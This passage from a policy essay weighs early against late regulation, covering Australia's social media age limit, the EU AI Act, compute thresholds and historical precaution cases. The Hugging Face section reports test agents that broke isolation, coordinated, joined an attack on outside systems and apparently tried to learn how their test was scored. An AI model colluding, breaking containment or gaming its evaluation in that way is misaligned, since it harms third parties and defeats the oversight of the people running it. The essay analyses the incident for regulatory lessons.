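The same dynamics could help a ban that got past the tipping point. Bursztyn and colleagues discuss setting the limit by school year instead of by birthday, so that classmates would leave and join together. Australia's rule came late for the country but, unlike rules on asbestos or CFCs, it comes early for each new group of children, who have no accounts to lose and fewer friends online. eSafety found that parents of children aged 10 to 12 felt less pressure than before to copy what other parents allow, but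 it did not find this change among parents of older children. If the limit works, it will probably work first for children who were in primary school when it began.

### What the first year can say about well-being

In the regulator's survey, children's sleep, self-esteem, distress and well-being had not changed after three months. 65.4 percent of children said the restrictions had made no difference to them, and 19.9 percent reported negative effects. Children used messaging services and online games more often, but they did not spend more time on sport or with friends in person.

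None of this shows that social media is harmless, because so few children left it. Suppose losing an account improves a child's mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, the size of the harm from Facebook's arrival at colleges. A fall of about ten percentage points in account ownership would then raise the average by less than 0.01. The smallest changes in average scores that the survey found statistically significant were around 0.09, roughly ten times as large. The survey does provide some evidence against the sudden crisis that some opponents of the law had feared among children who lost their accounts.

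Fewer parents now know what their children do online. This could prove harmful, because a child who meets a bully or a predator on a forbidden account may be less willing to ask for help. eSafety also suggests a less worrying explanation for the decline, that publicity about the law had made parents unusually attentive just before it took effect.

The government has responded by putting more pressure on the companies. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reports that the regulator was investigating five platforms and that ministers planned to double the maximum fine to 99 million Australian dollars. By October the regulator was preparing to sue Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram), TikTok, Snap and YouTube, according to *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Meta says the ban affected 1.5 million teenagers' accounts in its first year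 (iTnews, *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*).

### Juries and parliaments in 2026

American plaintiffs have found a way around Section 230 by suing over how platforms work instead of what users post. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing and running their services and awarded $6 million to a young woman who had used them since childhood. Her lawyers focused on features such as endless scrolling and autoplay. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading people about children's safety on its platforms. Both companies said they would appeal.

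These verdicts could change platforms more than many statutes would, since thousands of similar claims are waiting. But they are weak evidence about the average effect of social media, because a jury in an injury case decides whether a design contributed to one person's suffering. Liability also works late, because someone has to be hurt, grow up and win in court before a company pays.

Other governments are following Australia without waiting for its results. Barnes and colleagues report that the British government announced plans in June 2026 to bar platforms from serving anyone under 16, and that the French National Assembly has passed a bill setting the age limit at 15. Denmark, Spain, Malaysia and others are considering similar laws. The European Commission has focused on platform design instead, and in February 2026 it reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive features broke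 EU law.

### What a regulator could have known in 2006 and 2012

In 2006 nobody had evidence that social networks cause depression. But a well-informed regulator could have known that such products become harder to leave as they grow, since economists had studied the same effect in telephones and software. Sociologists had described tipping points in the 1970s. Media funded by advertising had always competed for attention, and anyone could see that a child could enter a false date of birth.

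Researchers could have carried out most of the 2022 study by about 2009, because colleges were already surveying students' mental health when Facebook arrived. Unlike the long delay with asbestos, this one happened mainly because nobody combined the survey data with records of Facebook's arrival.

Many design choices were still open in 2006. Facebook introduced its news feed that September, despite protests from hundreds of thousands of users, and added the "like" button only in 2009. A regulator could have required platforms to let users take their contacts to a competitor, to keep children's profiles private by default, or to share data with independent researchers. These rules would have imposed little burden and been easy to reverse, so under the decision rule for early control even a modest chance of harm would have justified them. A ban on teenagers in 2006 would have been much harder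 to defend, because it would have given up large and visible benefits to prevent a harm that nobody had measured.

By 2012 Facebook had a billion users, and far more of the trade-offs were visible. A 2011 survey by the researcher danah boyd and colleagues had found that more than half of American parents of 12-year-olds said their child had a Facebook account, and most of those parents had helped to create it. Facebook's minimum age of 13 was failing. Yet American regulators let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012. They later tried to undo the purchase, but a judge ruled against them in November 2025, partly because the market had changed so much.

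### Why rules on speech cost more than rules on products

When the FDA held back thalidomide, Americans could take another sedative. A rule that keeps people off a platform also limits what they can say, read and organise, so courts demand stronger reasons for it. The 1996 act that contained Section 230 also made it a crime to show minors indecent material online. The Supreme Court struck that part down a year later because it suppressed too much lawful speech among adults, but Section 230's shield for companies remained in force.

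Australia's law faces a similar test. In November 2026 its High Court heard two challenges, from a rights group and the online forum Reddit, who both argue that the ban infringes the constitution's implied freedom of political communication (ABC News, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, 2026). Reddit also objects on privacy grounds. The government answers that children have a right to be free from harm.

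Banning children from social media puts privacy at risk because a platform cannot identify children without checking adults too. Suppose a platform has ten million users, of whom 500,000 are under 16, and its software misclassifies 5 percent of the children and 5 percent of everyone else. It flags 475,000 children and misses 25,000. It also wrongly flags 475,000 adults and older teenagers, who must then show identification or lose their accounts. Half the people it flags are therefore old enough to have an account. A less strict check would wrongly flag fewer people but miss more children. According to *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026), many critics of such bans accept that social media can do harm and object mainly to these side effects.

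Rules on behaviour are also harder to enforce than rules on a factory's output, and Parson notes in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that they are more likely to restrict liberty. To enforce Australia's limit fully, a government would have to punish children, monitor their devices or require identification for most of the internet. Rules on design avoid much of this. A company that must turn off autoplay for everyone doesn't need to know anyone's age, and users can still say whatever they like. Design rules are still open to challenge, because platforms argue that choosing and arranging posts is a form of speech.

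## Artificial intelligence: rules written while the technology changes

Social media companies took years to build the features that regulators now want to restrict, but developers of artificial intelligence (AI) release stronger models every few months. A rule can therefore go out of date between its first draft and the day it takes effect. The EU proposed its AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. The Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject, took effect in August 2025, when hundreds of millions of people were already using such models.

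If early governance means binding control before wide use, Europe drafted its AI rules early but applied some of the most important ones late. The rules still came before most of the harm that people fear from AI, so nobody can yet compare them with the total harm, as epidemiologists can with asbestos. For now, the case mainly shows how well lawmakers can anticipate a technology that keeps changing.

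### What the EU's first draft foresaw and missed

The 2021 draft sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring, in which a government rates citizens by their behaviour. It classed others as high-risk, including software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or assesses loan applications. Developers of these systems had to manage the risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Chatbots had to disclose that they were machines. Most other systems faced no new duties.

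Much of this has aged well, since employers and banks did adopt such software and biased decisions are still a concern. But a general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, because the same model can write a poem or rank job applicants. The draft had no rules for such models, although OpenAI had presented one, GPT-3, almost a year earlier. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) points out that GPT-3 resembled earlier models in structure, but its larger size let it learn a new task from a few examples. This evidence was public in 2021, but the drafters may have missed its importance because they classified systems by purpose and had no category for general-purpose models.

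Member states added general-purpose AI to their version of the law in December 2022, days after ChatGPT appeared, but left the details for later. The European Parliament proposed more extensive duties in June 2023. France, Germany and Italy then resisted binding rules, partly to protect young European developers, and negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023. The Act entered into force in August 2024.

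Slow lawmaking improved the EU's AI Act. If the EU had finished it in early 2022, the law would have had no rules for the most important kind of AI. The EU's experience with genetically modified crops suggests that reopening the law could have taken many years.

Under the final Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Kolt and colleagues criticise the Act's definition of systemic risk because it covers only actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm. They argue that the definition largely leaves out failures that spread unpredictably between connected systems.

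### Rules in force and rules postponed

The EU amended the AI Act before much of it had taken effect. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the first formal amendments, which became law on 27 July 2026. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, give the new dates.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendments |
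|---|---|---|
| Bans on uses such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine those developers | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without consent, or images of child sexual abuse | Not in the original Act | December 2026 |
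| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and policing | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to late preparation. Technical standards, which tell companies how to comply in practice, were not ready, and neither were many of the national bodies that would check compliance. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that work on the standards is continuing. There was a real case for waiting, because a duty to manage risk "appropriately" is hard to follow or enforce without such detail.

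The delay also has drawbacks. Someone rejected by a biased hiring program in 2027 will lack the Act's specific protections, although laws on discrimination and personal data will still apply. The Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules in November 2025 (Euronews, 2025), but the delay became law only six days before the first of those rules would have applied. Companies that prepared on time therefore spent money that slower competitors saved, which may encourage companies to wait next time.

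The amendments also tightened the Act to address a harm its drafters had not covered. After 2024, apps that turn ordinary photographs into realistic nude images became widespread. The new ban covers systems built for that purpose. It also covers any system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such images if its provider lacks reasonable safeguards. What counts as reasonable depends partly on the state of the art, so the standard can rise without another amendment.

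### Counting computing power

Lawmakers who want to regulate only the most capable models need a way to identify them. Both the EU and California use a threshold based on compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

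California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires all "frontier developers" to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model. According to the National Law Review, those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A committee analysis for the California Assembly notes that the bill sets no particular safety standard and only makes developers explain what they do. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reports that New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

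Compute is an attractive measure for practical reasons. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the state wants a definition that is simple, that lets developers tell before training whether it will cover them, and whose result outsiders can verify. Developers know roughly how much compute they plan to use, but nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until it exists.

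A fixed threshold for training computation becomes both too broad and too narrow as technology changes. Kolt and colleagues cite estimates that the computing used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024, so more and more models cross any given threshold. When EU negotiators chose 10^25 operations, perhaps one or two models exceeded it. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30. Better methods also let developers build equally capable models with less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today can be matched with 10^25 in just over two years.

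This has already affected the California threshold. Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, published the company's training record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that were the most capable of their time.

Anthropic's count appears to match SB 53's in the most important respect, because both include the stages that follow pretraining. Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and the comparison would mean little if Anthropic had counted only that. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (which rewards a model for good answers) or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).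 If a company uses 0.7 × 10^26 operations for pretraining and 0.4 × 10^26 for later stages, the law therefore covers the model, though neither stage would reach the threshold alone. A forum comment by backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports a clarification from Anthropic that its figure also includes the later stages.

Most of the 2026 Claude models therefore probably fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic is probably still covered, because a company becomes a frontier developer by training, or starting to train, a single model above the threshold. It would still have to publish a plan for catastrophic risks, but its reports on new models below the threshold would be voluntary, because the law requires them only for frontier models. The gap matters more for a new company that builds a very capable model efficiently enough never to cross the threshold,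 because SB 53 would not apply to it at all. A model between California's threshold and the EU's would still face the EU's stricter duties if its developer sells it in Europe.

The news also weakens some plans for international agreements, which assume that inspectors could watch the few computing centres large enough to train dangerous models. backslashN fears that smaller, unmonitored centres may soon be enough. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replies that this depends on how much computing the most dangerous abilities require, and that Anthropic's strongest models may well have used more than 10^26 operations. Both are outsiders reasoning from partial figures, but smaller centres are clearly becoming able to train more capable models.

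Other measures also have faults. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a researcher who considers loss a much better measure than compute alone because it reflects gains in efficiency. Kaplan objects that pretraining loss leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A limit on loss could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may create other safety problems.

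A threshold could instead apply to a company's total spending on compute, which the company couldn't avoid by making each model smaller. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But much of that money pays for serving customers, and a small company with an unusually good method would still fall below the threshold. It probably makes most sense to use compute as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), and to use tests of what a model can do to decide which duties apply.

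California can't adjust its own threshold quickly, because only the legislature can change the definitions. The Department of Technology must recommend any changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. An earlier bill, the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, would have required a state agency to update the bill's definition each year by regulation, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The European Commission can already change the EU's threshold, and it can designate a model below the threshold if the model is capable enough.

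### What could make delay costly

Some decisions about AI are impossible to reverse, such as publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Nobody can recall the published copies, and anyone who has one can run the model on suitable computers. Users can also often remove the safety training with a little further training. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had leaked them to the public. A rule on publishing weights therefore has to be in place before developers publish them.

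Copies of published model weights do not decay the way CFCs in the atmosphere do, but they matter less as stronger models and better defences appear. Publishing weights also lets independent researchers inspect a model and small companies build on it. A blanket ban on publication would give up those benefits for every model to stop the few that are dangerous.

Dependence makes a technology harder to change, as Collingridge described. Companies build many products on the same general-purpose model, so a flaw in the model can appear in all of them at once. Kolt and colleagues give the example of AI that controls a water supply which also cools the data centres that run AI. A failure in one could disable the other. If a hospital or bank has dismissed the staff who used to do the work, switching off a faulty system may do more immediate harm than leaving it on.

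AI is also starting to speed up AI research, which leaves lawmakers less time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to help from AI. The EU's rules on high-risk uses will have taken more than six and a half years from proposal to application. At twice the earlier pace, AI would change as much in that time as it would have in 13 years before the speed-up.

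The future pace of AI progress is uncertain. According to another METR estimate, reported by Radar Digital, OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in the previous four years, but measures of what the models can do have not accelerated to match. A regulator who plans for steady progress could still be badly unprepared, while one who plans for explosive progress might restrict a great deal of useful work unnecessarily.

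### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with one another, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

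California's government said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under the law, a company must report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury, and the break-in injured nobody. If a model's deception causes no injury, the company must report it only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Lawmakers set the reporting threshold so high that it excluded a near miss, the kind of event from which a regulator could learn with the least harm.

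A report would have come after the attack anyway, so only a rule that affected how OpenAI ran the test could have changed the outcome. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, which may have prompted some extra care. But it leaves the choice of safeguards to the company, so no official could have insisted on stricter isolation beforehand.

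The EU's rules would probably not have prevented the break-in either. They require security measures and reports of serious incidents, but they apply to models that a company puts on the European market, and it is at best unclear whether they cover a company's internal tests. The Commission also could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, a few weeks after the attack.

The vetoed SB 1047 had a better chance of stopping the attack. It would have required developers to take reasonable care against critical harm and to be able to shut a model down. From 2026, they would also have had to hire outside auditors. Developers would have had to report a model's unprompted autonomous behaviour if it clearly raised the risk of critical harm. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have signed the earlier one. An auditor might have noticed that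 the agents could reach one another and the internet. But an auditor who checked the company's procedures on paper could easily have missed it, so the claim that SB 1047 would have stopped the attack is only plausible.

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. The suit shows that a state can act without a law that covers the incident. If it succeeds, other developers will have a strong financial reason to isolate their agents properly. Like the social media verdicts, though, such suits come only after someone has been harmed.

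### What AI rules have measurably changed

Few researchers have measured the effects of AI rules, and the best evidence comes from narrow ones. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers who use automated hiring tools to publish an independent bias audit. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted audits and 13 had posted the required notices to applicants. The law lets employers decide whether it covers their software, so outsiders cannot tell whether an employer without a published audit is breaking the law or exempt. State auditors later reviewed 32 companies and found at least 17 possible violations, where the city's enforcement agency had found one.

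SB 53 has some of the same weakness, because developers calculate their own compute. But it covers far fewer companies, and journalists and rivals watch all of them closely.

Italy provides a rare measurement of the losses a restriction causes. In spring 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared the daily output of more than 36,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Experienced programmers in Italy became less productive at routine tasks, while the less experienced briefly produced more and better code. The chatbots of that time were much weaker than today's, so losing access to one now would surely be a greater loss. In response to the order, OpenAI added an age check and a way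 for Europeans to object to its use of their data before it restored the service.

The effect on the safety of the most capable models is harder to isolate. Anthropic and OpenAI published plans for managing extreme risks in 2023, before any law required them, so the plans are weak evidence that SB 53 or the AI Act had an effect. Leading developers' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers compile, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, after the EU's duties had begun. The researchers had made the index more demanding in the meantime, and the Commission could not yet impose fines, so the fall is weak evidence that the duties failed. It does suggest that the duties achieved little quickly without enforcement.

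### The dispute over when to regulate

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues favour early binding limits in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024). They want governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable models and to halt it if worrying abilities appear. Licensing would work like drug approval, and supporters can cite Asilomar as a precedent for pausing research over a suspected risk. The argument is strongest for irreversible steps, such as publishing the weights of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

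A licensing agency would need to know which models are dangerous, but no test of a general-purpose model is as reliable as a good clinical trial. Developers can forecast a model's pretraining loss fairly well but not its particular abilities. Kolt and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o3, which solved more than 25 percent of a set of very hard mathematics problems after earlier models had solved 2 percent. The mathematician Terence Tao had predicted that the problems would remain too hard for AI for at least several years. So an agency could easily approve a dangerous model or hold back a useful one.

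Supporters of limits can answer that a limit need not certify a model as safe. Under Pachocki's proposal, a developer would not cross an agreed limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Regulators could also forbid specific actions, such as testing hacking agents without verifying that they are isolated. These narrower rules rely much less on prediction. But voluntary limits hold only while every leading developer finds them worth respecting.

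*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), a paper from George Washington University, argues that adaptive regulation, in which regulators revise rules on a schedule, should be the default because little is known about a new technology at first and the technology keeps changing. For extreme outcomes, it recommends separate planning in which officials imagine disasters in detail before there is any sign of them. The paper also expects companies to react to rules, for example by evading them. An AI developer could do this by keeping its training just below a compute threshold.

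Critics can object that a review matters only if somebody acts on it, and that each review gives industry another chance to weaken the rules. Kolt and colleagues compared four frameworks, including the AI Act and a voluntary American standard, and found that none specified what information should lead to a change. The most easily changed of the four, President Biden's 2023 order, was also the easiest to abolish. It required developers to report on their largest training runs, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

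The EU's amendments took eight months to go from proposal to law. They added a ban as well as postponing duties, so review does not always mean weaker rules. Kolt and colleagues defend open-ended standards because nobody can list every contingency in advance. Still, a stated trigger for review would help in some cases. California could, for instance, promise to reconsider its threshold whenever a model below it matches one above it in independent tests. That would have started a review in 2026 without waiting for the annual report.

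Kolt and colleagues argue that early intervention matters most when harm spreads through connected systems, because the harm from delay multiplies while the burdens of acting early usually only add up. They compare AI with a pandemic, in which closing borders helps only before the disease is widespread. The case for strong measures can therefore weaken over time, even as knowledge improves, because the measures no longer work.

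A simple example shows how much depends on that claim. Suppose that extra checks on an AI tool cost 50 whether a regulator imposes them now or later, and that a hidden fault, if there is one, has done 10 in damage so far. If the damage doubles every week, it reaches 10,240 after ten weeks. Under the decision rule for early control, the regulator should act now if the chance of a fault exceeds about 0.5 percent (50/10,280). If the damage instead grows by 10 a week, it reaches only 110 after ten weeks, and the threshold is about 33 percent (50/150).

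An opponent can fairly object that the pandemic comparison assumes what it needs to show, that harms from AI multiply as viruses do. Many of them, such as biased decisions on loans, grow only as fast as use of the product. In those cases, the usual objection to precaution, that it gives up the benefits of new technology, applies fully. Kolt and colleagues largely accept this, because they would relax the standard of evidence only where a risk is likely to spread fast, and they leave identifying those settings to later work. The cooperation between agents in the Hugging Face attack suggests that some such settings exist.

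Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give priority to resilience and institutional reform. They want stronger defences throughout society and institutions that can make use of AI's benefits. In medicine, for example, they would ask how to make drug trials faster and more efficient, instead of treating their present length as fixed. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on the models' abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI in this respect with electricity and the internet.

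They criticise executives who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and opponents of the industry who rely mainly on slowing progress. They also criticise people who protect existing arrangements for their own sake, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Their position resembles Wildavsky's and is similarly weak against catastrophes that leave little to recover. Defences also take years to build, and there might not be enough time if AI speeds up its own development.

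Kapoor and colleagues have two good replies. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available whatever limits governments adopt, so society will need the defences anyway. They also doubt that AI can yet carry out open-ended research by itself. Models have progressed rapidly on tasks with answers that a computer can check, but in their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. The second reply is weaker, because AI can greatly speed up research without being able to write a good paper alone, as METR's findings at Anthropic suggest. Kapoor and colleagues do not reject all restraint, and they accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time".

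## What the cases share, and why timing works differently for technologies, societies and ecosystems

Europe's duties on developers of general-purpose AI came late relative to the spread of chatbots, but probably early relative to the harm people fear most. Most of the other cases are also early in one sense and late in another. The table shows the timing of eight controls under each of the four meanings of "early".

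| Control | Before a credible warning? | Before wide use? | Before entrenchment? | Before most of the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos: British dust rules, 1931 | No, 33 years after | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Asbestos: British general ban, 1999 | No, 101 years after | No | No | Before most deaths, after most exposure |
| Thalidomide: American safety review, 1960–61 | Yes, for birth defects | Yes | Yes | Yes |
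| Recombinant DNA: American guidelines, 1976 | No, 3 years after | Yes | Yes | No known harm |
| CFCs: Montreal Protocol, 1987 | No, 13 years after | No | Partly, since substitutes were close | Yes |
| GM crops: European halt, 1998 | No, but nobody has confirmed the warnings about food | Yes, in Europe | Yes, in Europe | No known illness |
| Social media: Australian age limit, 2025 | No | No | No | Unclear |
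| AI: European duties on general-purpose models, 2025 | No | No | Partly | Probably, if the worst fears are right |

Four of the eight controls came before wide use, but only one of those four, the thalidomide review, clearly prevented much harm. British inspectors hardly enforced the dust rules. The hazards of routine recombinant DNA work and of eating GM food seem to have been small, so there was little illness for early control to prevent. The Montreal Protocol came after half a century of use and probably prevented more damage than any of the others. Circumstances also varied widely, so the date of a control alone is a poor guide to its results.

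| Case | What people knew when control came | Who had to comply | Could people undo the harm? | Quality of the counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | In 1931, that dust scarred lungs; by 1999, nearly everything | Factories, later the whole building trade | No | Fair: Swedes born before and after the restrictions |
| Thalidomide | That the evidence of safety was poor | One company | No, but new cases ended soon after sales did | Good: the same drug under different rules |
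| Recombinant DNA | How harm might happen, but no example of it | A few laboratories, mostly with public grants | Probably not, if a dangerous organism had spread | Weak for rare disasters, better for routine work |
| CFCs | A strong theory and a hole in the ozone layer | A few chemical companies, then every country | Yes, over decades | Fair: models that depend on assumed growth |
| GM crops | No proven illness, some ecological concerns | Seed companies and farmers | Partly: farmers can stop planting, but resistant weeds remain | Fair: thirty years of planting elsewhere |
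| Social media | A small average harm to young adults, less about children | Ten platforms and millions of children | Partly | Good for Facebook's arrival at colleges, weak so far for the age limit |
| AI | Some present harms, disputed future ones | A few leading developers, perhaps many later | Sometimes, but nobody can recall published weights | Very weak |

Regulation worked best when few parties had to comply and those parties needed something from the regulators. Merrell could not sell thalidomide without the FDA's consent, biologists needed NIH grants, and chemical companies wanted a market for their CFC substitutes. Having few parties to regulate was not enough by itself, since British inspectors knew where the asbestos factories were and still rarely prosecuted anyone.

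In several cases, somebody had useful information long before regulators acted on it. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* (2001) calls this "institutional ignorance", and uses "societal ignorance" for cases in which nobody knows. British officials heard about deaths among asbestos workers in 1906 and did not investigate. Before 1974, by contrast, nobody suspected that CFCs could destroy ozone. Governments can reduce institutional ignorance fairly cheaply by keeping health records and following up reports. They have only general precautions against societal ignorance, such as requiring tests before sale or avoiding chemicals that last for decades.

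### Collections of ignored warnings

Seven cases are too few to show how often early warnings prove right. The European Environment Agency's two "Late lessons from early warnings" reports (2001 and 2013) contain 34 case studies, including asbestos, CFCs and leaded petrol. In many of them, officials took years or decades to respond to a credible warning, and in some, more than a century.

The reports are good evidence about how delay happens. During Britain's mad cow crisis, for example, ministers kept saying there was no evidence that the disease could spread in certain ways, when nobody was looking for that evidence. Vets identified the disease in 1986, but researchers did not start testing whether cows passed it to their calves until 1989. The tests eventually showed that cows did.

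Regulators sometimes acted quickly. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* describes three chemicals for which four to seven cases of very rare cancers or damaged sperm were enough to bring prompt action. The chemicals were a synthetic hormone given to pregnant women, a raw material for plastic and a pesticide. The limb defects caused by thalidomide were also distinctive. But lung cancer and teenage depression are common and have many causes, so a doctor who sees a few more cases has little reason to suspect asbestos or Instagram. The timing of controls may depend as much on how recognisable the harm is as on how cautious the government is.

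The case studies cannot show how often a warning deserves action, because most of them are about hazards that proved real. Suppose officials receive 1,000 warnings, 100 of them true, and ignore nine out of ten at random. They will ignore about 90 true warnings and 810 false ones. A historian who collects disasters will find the 90 and conclude that officials should have listened, although each warning had only a 10 percent chance of being true. The European Environment Agency acknowledges that most of its cases are false negatives. Only five of the 34 describe precautionary action, and one of those is Europe's regulation of GM crops.

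Researchers cannot avoid this problem by comparing a cautious part of the world with a bolder one, because such places do not exist. *The Reality of Precaution* (Fabry and Garbasso, 2014) summarises a book of the same name that compared risk regulation in Europe and the United States and found neither more precautionary overall. Each was cautious about some risks and not others. Europe was cautious about GM crops, for example, and the United States about new drugs around 1960. Since governments choose which risks to treat cautiously, we can learn little about what caution achieves by comparing whole regions.

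The sociologist Allan Mazur used a less biased list. He took 31 public health warnings from 1948 to 1971 that an earlier researcher had catalogued in the 1970s, before the outcomes of many were known. According to Resources for the Future's *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, 18 of the 31 proved valid. Warnings from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions were more often true than those from officials or campaigners. The amount of news coverage a warning received was unrelated to whether it was true.

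A record of 18 in 31 is far above the 8 percent threshold in the decision rule's worked example, so it would justify inexpensive precautions in most cases. But the list contains only warnings that became public controversies, which may have been better founded than those journalists ignored. It also includes some hazards that were already well documented, such as asbestos and X-rays, as Resources for the Future notes in *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?*. First suspicions about new products could prove right much less often.

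### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The editors of the 2001 report asked industry representatives for examples of precaution that had proved unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable. Researchers later made a more systematic search. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), examined 88 cases that critics of regulation had described as overreactions. They drew most of them from a few books, including one by Wildavsky and Mazur's own. To count as a regulatory false positive, a case had to meet two conditions:

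- Regulators suspected that an activity posed a risk and took measures to reduce it.
- Later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the activity did not pose that risk.

Bans, restrictions and compulsory labels counted as measures, but further study of the risk did not. Hansen and Tickner's full list divides as follows.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
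| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| The evidence was uncertain or disputed | 32 | GM organisms |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The alleged link between the MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 | Nitrites, which can form carcinogens but prevent botulism in cured meat |
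| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, caused bladder cancer in rats, and from 1977 American law required a warning label. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism did not apply to people. In the second false positive, American regulators were long reluctant to let companies sterilise food with radiation. The other two were reactions to natural threats. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a fungus to devastate the crop again, and in 1976 the government tried to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu.

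The swine flu programme did the most harm. After an outbreak at an army base killed one soldier, about 40 million people were vaccinated, but no epidemic came. Between one in 200,000 and one in 100,000 vaccinated people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, compared with fewer than one in a million other people. Even so, the decision may have been reasonable. The 1968 flu pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of such a loss, spending $135 million was worthwhile as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 7 percent. Lawsuits and other expenses raised the final bill to roughly $224 million, which raises that threshold to about 11 percent.

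One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer. This would have let officials decide later whether to vaccinate, but they rejected the idea because distribution would take too long once people were falling ill. Many precautions allow a similar intermediate step, which a simple comparison between acting early and waiting leaves out.

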